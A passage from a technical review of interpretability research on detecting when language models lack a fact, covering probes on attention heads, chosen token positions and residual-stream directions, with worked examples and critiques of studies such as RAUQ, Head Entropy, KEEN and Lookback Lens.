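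The evidence for the last step is that in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the top-scoring word in at least one attention layer's output to the last token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The heads do more than copy the attribute, which ranked about 1,000th on average among all vocabulary tokens in the subject's hidden state but first in the attention layer's output.

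For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues also found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, so even successful recall doesn't depend on just a few heads.

The model answered all of these prompts correctly, so any account of how recall fails is an inference. The early layers might add no information about the subject, the relation might fail to pick out the right attribute, or the head might attend to the wrong place. In the first case, the gap arises in the feed-forward layers and the head only passes it on. A researcher could still detect the gap at the head, but silencing or boosting that head would not supply the missing fact.

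Researchers measure both a head's output, which is the vector it adds to the hidden state, and its attention pattern, which is the set of weights it gives to earlier tokens. A head can produce a different output with the same pattern if the tokens it reads from change.

### Reading a head's output

The first well-known search of this kind, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It trained a separate linear probe on the output of each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. The model read each pair, and each probe predicted from its head's output at the last token whether the answer was true.

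Many heads did no better than chance. The best one, head 18 in layer 14, classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. Choosing the best of 1,024 heads on the same pairs used to measure its accuracy inflates that figure, but with roughly 1,200 held-out pairs, luck could add only about five points. The random split is a bigger concern because Li and colleagues divided the pairs rather than the questions, so the probe could have been trained on some answers to a question and tested on very similar ones.

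Even within the best head, the information lay along more than one direction. Li and colleagues trained a second probe restricted to directions at right angles to the first probe's, and it still beat chance. They then intervened on the strongest heads to shift the model towards true answers.

Their label is whether an answer written by someone other than the model is true, as in Azaria and Mitchell's experiment. TruthfulQA also concentrates on popular errors, which a model may have learned thoroughly from its training text, so a head that separates myths from facts may not react when the model has no information.

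Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues repeated the search on simple factual statements in English and Catalan, using Águila-7B (*Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, 2025). They first edited the model's feed-forward weights to replace 1,000 facts with false ones, then trained a probe on each head to tell the original object from its replacement. The best heads reached 78.1% and 82.2% in two language combinations. Strong single heads therefore also appear outside TruthfulQA, but it is unclear what they detect. Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" is a diffuse notion in a model that has just learned the replacement. The heads may be separating what the edited model now predicts from what it used to predict.

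### Attention to the question and to a supplied text

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) extended the recall account to wrong answers. They treated a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", the constraint is the player's name. They ran more than 40,000 prompts through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, they measured how strongly the last token attended to the constraint's tokens and the length of the vector the heads carried over from those tokens. Answers were more often wrong when attention to the constraint was weak. Larger models attended to the constraint more and answered more questions correctly.

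However, attention also correlates with fame. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a basketball player's popularity from the attention weights alone. They measured popularity by the number of site links on the player's Wikidata page, and the rank correlation was at least 0.65 in all three models. The weights may therefore reflect familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of the birth year, the same problem as in the Tiztoutine example.

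In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) study a different kind of error, in which the model departs from correct information in its prompt. For each head they compute a lookback ratio, which is the average attention weight per token of the supplied text, divided by the sum of that average and the average weight per generated token. Suppose a head gives a 100-token article a total weight of 0.6 and ten generated tokens a total of 0.4. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.006/0.046, or about 0.13, although most of the attention is on the article. A linear classifier then uses the ratios from all the heads to predict whether a generated passage is faithful to the supplied text.

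Researchers still work with this feature, and *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models through their attention maps, describes it in detail. But Chuang and colleagues designed the feature to detect when a model departs from a supplied text. A model can do that even when it knows the relevant facts, so the feature's success at this task is not evidence about the knowledge boundary.

### RAUQ and attention to the preceding token

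A more recent method, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), relies on heads that attend to the token just before the current one. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with an example in which Llama-3.1 8B was asked "What is King Henry holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII?" The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer mentioned a falcon. In layer 29, most heads gave the preceding token little weight throughout the answer, but head 25 gave it relatively high weight at the correct tokens and much less at "falcon".

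They then compared the model's ten best and ten worst answers to TruthfulQA questions, as scored by AlignScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer matches the reference. For every head in layers 23 and 29, they averaged the attention to the preceding token over each whole answer. Certain heads had clearly higher averages in the correct answers, but averaging all the heads in a layer hid most of the difference. Attention to the token two places back differed much less between good and bad answers, and attention to tokens further back hardly differed.

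Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that attention to the preceding token reflects how naturally the current token follows from it. They argue that a hallucinating model falls back on what usually comes next in texts on that topic, and attends less to the immediate context. They found similar patterns in other models, and in answers, summaries and translations. But correct and incorrect answers also differ in wording. For instance, a head might attend more to the preceding token in the middle of a long name than at the start of a new word, which could produce a difference in attention unrelated to knowledge. Comparing correct and incorrect answers of the same length and form would test this.

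To choose heads, RAUQ applies a simple rule to each answer. In every layer $l$, it takes the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token:

$$h_l = \arg\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $i-1$ when the current token is $i$. The rule uses no correctness labels. It picks a head by how much weight it normally gives to the previous token, assuming that a head with a high normal weight has the most room to fall. When Vazhentsev and colleagues instead used a small labelled set to pick the best head in each layer, average performance was about the same, so the rule seems to lose little by not using labels.

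RAUQ then computes a confidence score for each token in turn. The first token's score $c_1$ is simply its probability. For every later token,

$$c_i = \alpha\, P_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$, $a_{i,i-1}$ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The score carries over from token to token because a model can make a doubtful choice early in an answer and then continue from it with great confidence.

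The setting for base models is $\alpha = 0.2$. If the first token has a confidence of 0.9, the second token has a probability of 0.8, and the head gives the first token a weight of 0.6, the second token's score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.592. If the weight is only 0.1, the score is 0.16 + 0.072 = 0.232. The second token's probability is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the head's weight.

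A third token with probability 0.8 and attention 0.6 would score 0.444 in the first case and 0.271 in the second, because a low score lowers the scores after it. If every later token had the same probability and attention, both sequences would settle at about 0.31. A low score late in an answer is therefore normal, and the scores are useful only for comparing answers.

To score the whole answer, RAUQ averages the logarithms of the token scores and reverses the sign, so a higher number means more uncertainty. This gives 0.31 and 0.78 for the two-token answers above. RAUQ repeats the calculation for each layer in roughly the middle third of the model and keeps the highest result. In Llama-3.1 8B these are layers 10 to 22, which leaves out layers 23 and 29, the two that Vazhentsev and colleagues used to illustrate the effect. The head in the falcon example shows the kind of pattern they were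 looking for, but RAUQ would not use it.

For instruction-tuned models, RAUQ sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaces the token's probability with a measure based on the entropy of all the next-token probabilities. The head then has much less influence. With the probabilities and weights from the example, the scores at $\alpha = 0.9$ would be 0.774 and 0.729, a difference of 6%, while at $\alpha = 0.2$ one score is two and a half times the other. At $\alpha = 1$ the heads have no effect, and RAUQ becomes perplexity, a standard measure based only on token probabilities.

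RAUQ's good results against other label-free detectors therefore don't measure what the heads could do alone. Better evidence comes from removing parts of the formula. Taking out either the attention weights or the recurrence often made RAUQ substantially worse. Vazhentsev and colleagues had described the falcon case as a drop below the head's recent average, but the versions they tested that respond to such a drop did no better overall than the plain weight. Replacing the weights with scores from integrated gradients, a method that estimates each input's influence on an output, lowered performance by only 0.4% on average. RAUQ may need some measure of how much each head contributes, rather than the attention weight in particular.

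The errors that RAUQ misses fit the recall account. On TruthfulQA, most of the wrong answers it rated as confident were common misbeliefs. A model that learned a myth in training can recall it through the same heads and in the same way as a fact. The question lies outside the knowledge boundary because the model answers it wrongly, even though recall worked normally.

### Head Entropy and the spread of attention

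Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, ignore which tokens a head attends to and measure only how widely its attention is spread. Their measure is the 2-Rényi entropy,

$$H = -\log \sum_j a_j^2$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and the weights add up to one.

Suppose a head can attend to four tokens. If each gets an attention weight of 0.25, the squared weights add up to 0.25 and the entropy, defined here as minus the natural log of that sum, is log 4, or 1.39. If one token gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the squares add up to 0.941 and the entropy is 0.06. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 4 for the even pattern and 1.06 for the concentrated one.

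The entropy of a head's attention doesn't depend on which tokens receive the weight. If a head moved a weight of 0.97 from the preceding token to the first token of the prompt, its contribution to RAUQ would fall sharply but its entropy would stay the same. If the weight spread out over many tokens instead, both would change.

Ostmeier and colleagues average each head's entropy over the tokens of the question or of the answer, then use these averages in a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict whether the answer is correct. This resembles the method that Gao and colleagues used to find H-Neurons, with heads in place of neurons. But Ostmeier and colleagues trained on 50,000 questions from each dataset, and a model such as Llama-3.1 8B has only 1,024 heads, so they had enough examples to fit a probe that used many heads. Starting with the last layer's heads and adding earlier layers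 five at a time, they found predictive heads outside the last layer as well. Head Entropy can be measured in individual heads, but these results don't show that only a few heads carry the signal.

The tests covered five instruction-tuned models, three Qwen3 and two Llama, on three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.88 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. A classifier on lookback ratios averaged 0.86 on the same datasets, although two of them, TriviaQA and MedMCQA, supply no passage for an answer to depart from. TriviaQA is the clearest test of the knowledge boundary because the model has to answer from memory. HotpotQA supplies passages that contain the answer, and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, lists the answer options.

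A probe on these entropies could also pick up the length of the text. A head that can attend to $t$ tokens has a maximum entropy of $\log t$, so longer texts allow higher values. If a model makes more mistakes on long questions, or gives longer answers when it is unsure, the entropies would predict errors partly because they reflect length. Comparing questions and answers of equal length would show how well the entropies predict errors without this effect.

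### The argument from training stability

Ostmeier and colleagues also suggest why spread-out attention should accompany wrong answers. The norm of the softmax Jacobian measures how much the attention weights change overall when the scores change slightly. They argue that this norm is larger when attention is more spread out, as measured by 2-Rényi entropy, so each training step disturbs spread-out patterns more than concentrated ones. Training should therefore gradually weaken the spread-out patterns and preserve the concentrated ones. If a head's attention is spread out while the model answers a question, the model is probably dealing with something it did not learn well. They call this a motivating explanation, "not a formal guarantee".

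Ostmeier and colleagues tracked head entropies and TriviaQA accuracy across the released training checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo2-1B. They report that the results confirm the predicted downward pressure on entropy. But a general decline is weak support for the rest of the argument, because heads could become more concentrated simply by specialising during training. The decline also does not show that the finished model's attention spreads out on the particular facts it failed to learn.

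The mathematical step also has a gap. For weights $a_j$, the Jacobian's squared norm is

$$\lVert J \rVert^2 = \sum_j a_j^2 - 2\sum_j a_j^3 + \Big(\sum_j a_j^2\Big)^2$$

Working this out for a few patterns shows that the norm does not always rise with entropy.

| Attention pattern | 2-Rényi entropy | Norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on one token, 0.01 on each of three others | 0.06 | 0.04 |
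| Even over 2 tokens | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Even over 4 tokens | 1.39 | 0.43 |
| Even over 100 tokens | 4.61 | 0.10 |

The norm rises as attention moves from the concentrated pattern to an even split over two tokens, then falls as entropy keeps rising. Ostmeier and colleagues state that the norm rises monotonically with entropy, which is not true in general. By their own reasoning, attention spread evenly over 100 tokens should be more stable in training than attention split between two.

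In the trained probe, high entropy counts in favour of the answer in some heads and against it in others. This is another difficulty for the argument, because if spread-out attention always meant poorly learned material, high entropy should count against the answer in every head. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain this. The prediction results do not depend on the theory, because the probe learns each head's weight and sign from labelled answers.

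### A null result on attention locality

One experiment found no sign of the knowledge boundary in attention patterns. In *Knowing Before Speaking*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kim (2026) compared 30 TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly with 30 that it got wrong. Kim measured each head's locality, the share of its attention that falls within a window of three tokens, and divided the heads into those that mostly attend nearby and those that mostly attend further away. Neither group differed significantly between known and unknown questions (p = 0.92 and p = 0.86). Kim does not say which model this experiment used, but the paper's other experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

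Kim concludes that the signal lies in the hidden states and not in attention patterns, but the experiment is too small to support that. With 30 questions in each group, a standard test could easily miss a moderate effect, because it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

Averaging over heads makes a localised effect even harder to find. If one head in a group of 500 moved half its attention away from nearby tokens, the group's average locality would change by only 0.001. Vazhentsev and colleagues lost most of their signal when they averaged over the 32 heads in one layer. Kim also averaged over every position in the text, but in the falcon example the drop occurred at one token.

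Ostmeier and colleagues' results also count against Kim's conclusion. Their probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA using only the attention patterns on the question, before the model began to answer. They kept the heads separate, measured the spread of attention rather than its locality, and had tens of thousands of training questions. Some of that 0.79 may come from the length or type of the question, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that attention patterns carry no usable information.

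A signal in the hidden states does not rule out one in the attention heads, because the heads add their output to those states. However, Kim's result is evidence against a large, general shift in which most heads attend more, or less, to nearby tokens when a model lacks a fact. Testing for an effect in a few heads would require comparing each head separately at the tokens that state the answer, using hundreds of questions and correcting for testing about a thousand heads at once.

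## The case for particular tokens

While Kim averaged attention over every position in the text, other researchers read the full hidden state only at chosen tokens. Some conclude that a few positions contain most of the useful information.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so a probe has more information available at later tokens.

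| Position | In the example | What the hidden state can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject's name | "Connecticut" in the question | What the model has stored about the subject |
| Last token of the question | The question mark | The subject and the fact the question asks for |
| Exact answer tokens | "Hartford" | The question and the answer the model chose |
| First token after the answer | The comma | The question and the complete answer |

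### The subject's name

According to Geva and colleagues' account of recall, early layers gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) builds on this account to estimate how much a model knows about a subject before the model generates any text.

Their probe is called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities). The model reads a neutral sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon". KEEN takes the hidden state at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. It rescales each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and averages the three vectors into one vector $z$. The score is

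$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Gottesman and Geva trained the weights to match the share of questions about each subject that the model answers correctly. They used 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and kept some subjects back for testing.

Across six models, the correlation between KEEN's score and the measured share ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation between subjects, though with only five questions per subject, some of that variation is chance. Probes on the output of the last attention layer or the last feed-forward layer did worse, at 0.49 to 0.63. But KEEN reads from earlier layers than these probes, so its advantage may come from depth rather than from using the full hidden state.

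Popularity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, but raw page views are a weak baseline because a few very famous subjects have enormous counts. Gottesman and Geva also tested a baseline that used the logarithm of popularity. KEEN still did better in almost every case, but the two were practically equal at predicting the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies (0.66 for KEEN and 0.65 for popularity).

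Better evidence comes from changing what a model knows. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the subject's KEEN score rose by 0.18. The subjects' fame had not changed, so KEEN must be measuring something about the model, although the extra text would also have made the model more familiar with each name.

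Accuracy on other subjects fell after fine-tuning, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 of these subjects, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then copied the subject's hidden states from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between. This restored accuracy almost to its original level. The model still encoded the facts, but its later layers no longer retrieved them. A probe on the subject's name can therefore miss errors that arise later in recall.

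KEEN also gives only one score per subject. In the Tiztoutine example, the score would be the same for the town's country, which the model knows, and its population, which it doesn't.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, also read the last token of a name, but trained their probe to tell real names from invented ones. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.9 in Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters, and worked best just before the middle layers. Its labels mark familiarity, so they are even further from the knowledge boundary than KEEN's.

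### Exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, whatever the model writes afterwards. To find them, they first search the reply for the reference answer. If it isn't there, they prompt Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy the short answer out of the reply, then check that the copied text occurs there. They allow five attempts and drop the question if none works. Gao and colleagues later marked the same kind of token when they searched for H-Neurons.

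For factual questions, this procedure locates correct answers by matching text and wrong ones mostly with a language model. If the two methods tend to select slightly different spans, for instance with or without a person's first name, a probe could use that difference to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Having a language model extract every answer would avoid this. That seems feasible, because in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA samples, four models extracted the answers from 95% to 99% of their own replies.

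Orgad and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position, then used validation data to choose the best layer for each position. The table shows the selected probes' AUROC on TriviaQA. The last column shows the AUROC of a detector that needs no training and uses the lowest probability the model gave to any exact answer token.

| Model | End of question | Last exact answer token | First token after it | Last token of reply | Lowest answer-token probability |
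|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Moving the probe from the last token of the reply to the exact answer raised AUROC by 0.14 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, but by 0.01 to 0.05 in the other three models. On questions about who played a given film role, probing the exact answer worked slightly worse than probing the last token in both base models. The gain was larger and more consistent on mathematics problems, at 0.13 to 0.18, but these problems depend more on calculation than on stored facts.

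In the two base models, the lowest token probability does as well as the probe on TriviaQA. Locating the answer seems to be enough there, and the hidden state adds little, though it adds more in the instruction-tuned models.

The signal follows a similar pattern across most datasets and models. It is strong immediately after the question, weakens during the reply's introductory words, and peaks at the exact answer. It rises again towards the end, but not to its peak. Probes usually work best in the middle layers or later. They read the output of feed-forward layers, but preliminary tests on the residual stream and on attention heads gave similar results. The peak at the answer is therefore not evidence for neurons over heads, or for either over a distributed signal.

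Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but they counted any score below 0.5 as its mirror image (0.4 became 0.6), so none could fall below that level. A more informative comparison is with a detector that uses only the model's scores for the exact answer tokens, which the probes seldom beat on a new dataset. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA without its supporting passages, and the film questions. A detector for missing facts needs this kind of transfer, but it doesn't support the idea of a single signal of truth that works across all tasks.

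### Confidence stored after the answer

The first token after the answer predicts errors about as well as the answer itself. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran and colleagues found that this position also affects the confidence a model reports. They showed Gemma 3 27B a TriviaQA question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model had to give its rating.

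The line break comes before the request for a confidence rating, so its hidden state cannot reflect that request. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, the hidden state at the line break should not specifically represent confidence. But if the model evaluates its answer automatically and stores the result there, changing that hidden state should change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the line break in several ways, using the next token as a control.

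| Intervention | Effect at the line break |
|---|---|
| Add the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases, or subtract it | Raises or lowers the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 |
| Replace the answer tokens with averages, which destroys confidence, then restore the original hidden state at one position | Recovers 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25 (control: −1%) |
| Replace the hidden state with an average over other questions | Partly disrupts the rating |
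| Insert the hidden state from another question | Moves the rating towards that question's confidence |

The last test is the most informative because it addresses the possibility that the line break might only carry the content of the answer. Inserting any foreign hidden state causes some disruption, so Kumaran and colleagues compared donors of opposite confidence with donors of similar confidence. Donors of opposite confidence shifted the rating in the expected direction, beyond the general disruption, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same.

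To trace the route, they blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and did so in earlier layers. This fits a path from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the hundred or more tokens between them.

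Probes could read both confidence and correctness at the control token as well as at the line break, but interventions at the control token had no effect. Finding a signal at a token is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it there.

The stored quantity is also closer to the model's later rating of its answer than to whether the answer is right. Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Token probabilities account for only part of the variation in ratings. Six summaries of them together explained 10%, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

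### Predicting success and judging an answer

The same interventions at the last token before the answer had no effect on Gemma's rating. A signal there may still predict errors, but the model doesn't seem to use it when rating its answer. Studies that probe before the answer may therefore be measuring something different from studies that probe after it, and their scores are not directly comparable.

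A probe applied before the model answers can only estimate the chance that the answer will be correct. Suppose that, with random sampling, a model answers half of its questions correctly 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Even a probe that estimated these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70, because it must give the same score to every answer to a given question. A probe applied to the answer itself could in principle reach 1.0. The filter that Gao and colleagues used removes this limit on the earlier probe, because it keeps only questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

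Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe can tell correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick the one most likely to be correct, which a probe that reads only the question could not do. The chosen answers were correct more often than Mistral-7B-Instruct's usual answers, by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

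Random sampling doesn't explain the gap between positions in the TriviaQA table, however, because there the model always chose its most probable next token, so each question had exactly one answer. At the exact answer, the model has done more processing, and the probe can also respond to the answer's wording, such as whether it is a common or an obscure name. A higher score at that position may come from judging the written answer more accurately, so it is not in itself evidence of a clearer record of what the model knows.

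### Long answers and written reasoning

Exact answer tokens are easy to identify when a reply states one short fact, but a biography may state dozens. According to *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes struggle to detect hallucinated names and other entities in long texts because they make up so little of the text. The paper proposes a small non-linear network that scores each token. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also scores every token, from 0 to 1. The detector in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) learns which tokens to use from replies that are labeled correct or wrong only as a whole. During training, it selects the most suspicious tokens in both kinds of reply.

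Written reasoning has no single decisive token, because correctness can change at several positions within one chain of steps (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026). Some evidence favours the end of the chain. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares fixed-size windows along the sequence of the model's confidence values. On mathematics and general-knowledge tests, windows nearer the end usually separated right from wrong answers better.

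Kumaran and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their probes read its confidence increasingly well as the reasoning went on, and worked about as well at the last reasoning token as at the line break after the answer. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average no longer affected the rating, presumably because the model could get the same information from the reasoning.

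Other experiments point to tokens near the beginning of the reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), researchers transplanted hidden states from individual reasoning tokens to see whether the model would then solve the problem. The success rate was highest for tokens in the first quarter of the reasoning and fell in each later quarter. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) searches the early steps for critical tokens, after which the model rarely reaches the right answer. Replacing these tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random tokens.

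These results are compatible. An early token can determine the outcome, but the outcome may be easier to detect near the end, when the answer is almost fixed. The best position for predicting an error may therefore be a poor place to correct it.

A detector can also use a token's position as a shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that describe images. A detector that used only how far into the caption an object was first mentioned did about as well as leading detectors that read the model's internal activity, although it had no information about the image or the object. A detector that scores every token of a long answer could learn the same shortcut, so researchers need to compare it with one that uses position alone.

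## The case for a signal spread across the residual stream

On the distributed view, a model's hidden states lie further along a certain direction, on average, for questions it will answer correctly than for those it will get wrong. Many neurons and heads each shift the hidden state slightly along that direction, and a linear probe can detect the combined shift at many successive layers. The view builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a property such as sentiment or truth as a direction.

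Most of the evidence is about how well probes can read such a direction and at which layers, with much less about how many components write to it.

### A direction computed from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for the direction at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They had six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answer TriviaQA questions. They then sorted the hidden states at one layer into those that preceded correct answers and those that preceded wrong ones. If the two groups have the averages $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and $\mu$ is the midpoint between them, the direction and the score of a new hidden state $h$ are

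$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new hidden state of (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so its score is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. The score is positive, so the new state is on the side of the correct answers.

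Taking the difference of two averages over thousands of questions gives nearly every coordinate of $w$ some weight, because the averages almost never agree exactly. This happens however the model works, just as an L1 probe always returns a short list. The spread of weights in $w$ is therefore no evidence for the distributed view. The informative results are how well the direction predicts, at which layers, and on which questions.

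Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and computed the direction on other TriviaQA questions. They then tested it, without retraining, on questions about the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, Olympic gold medalists and simple sums, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table gives the AUROC on each set. Layer numbers start at 0.

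| Model | Best layer | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
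| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Finding the direction takes little data. A direction computed from 2,560 questions did as well as one computed from the full set of about 48,500, and even 160 gave good results.

For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained predictors without access to the model's internal state, using only an embedding of the question: a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces to represent the text's meaning. On TriviaQA, the predictor built from decision trees beat the direction for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. Much of what predicts success on trivia is therefore present in the question itself.

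The direction did better on new subjects. It beat both the embedding predictors and the models' verbally stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons on birth years, cities, medals and sums. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden state contains information about the model's competence that the question's meaning does not. The comparison is slightly uneven, because logistic regression and decision trees can fit the quirks of trivia questions more closely than a difference of averages can. Computing a difference of averages on the embeddings too would make the comparison fairer, and training the probe on a different model's hidden states would be a stricter control.

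Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also computed a separate direction on each dataset. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, whereas they should have been roughly the same if correctness had one direction. The exceptions were the directions for cities and birth years, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. The researchers conclude that some of the directions reflect cues peculiar to one dataset. TriviaQA's direction transferred best, probably because its questions are so varied that few such cues are common to all of them.

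### Mathematics and "I don't know"

In mathematics, the direction is weak only on word problems. It predicts success on sums such as 5 plus 2 quite well, but is close to chance on the word problems in GSM8K. Even when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked the best layer for GSM8K after seeing the results, AUROC reached only 0.55 to 0.68, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the weakness.

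A direction computed on GSM8K itself had a classification accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for the TriviaQA direction. So the hidden state does contain some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result. A probe trained on programming tasks predicted from the last prompt token whether the model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, but the researchers had first subtracted from every coordinate whatever length could predict linearly, so the probe could not simply be using length.

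Long written reasoning may also make the signal harder to read with a linear probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks, both reading the hidden state before the model starts its reply. The two predicted success about equally well under ordinary conditions. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ran at its high reasoning setting, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the network's was 0.76. These hidden states came before any reasoning, so the reasoning cannot have changed them, although the paper suggests that it transforms them so that a straight line no longer separates them. A simpler explanation is that extra reasoning changes which questions the model gets right, and that a linear probe has more trouble predicting the new set.

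Some models in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study replied "I don't know" even though the prompt called for an answer in a fixed format. The questions that drew this reply scored lower along the direction than questions the models attempted and got wrong. This may be partly because the researchers counted these replies as wrong when they computed the direction, which pulled the average for wrong answers towards them. However, Mistral 7B also replied "I don't know" to one of its lowest-scoring birth-year questions, and the researchers did not use any birth-year questions to compute the direction.

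Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction measures confidence. Mistral 7B's extreme cases fit this reading, but they would fit a measure of fame equally well. The highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the highest-scoring wrong answers included 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

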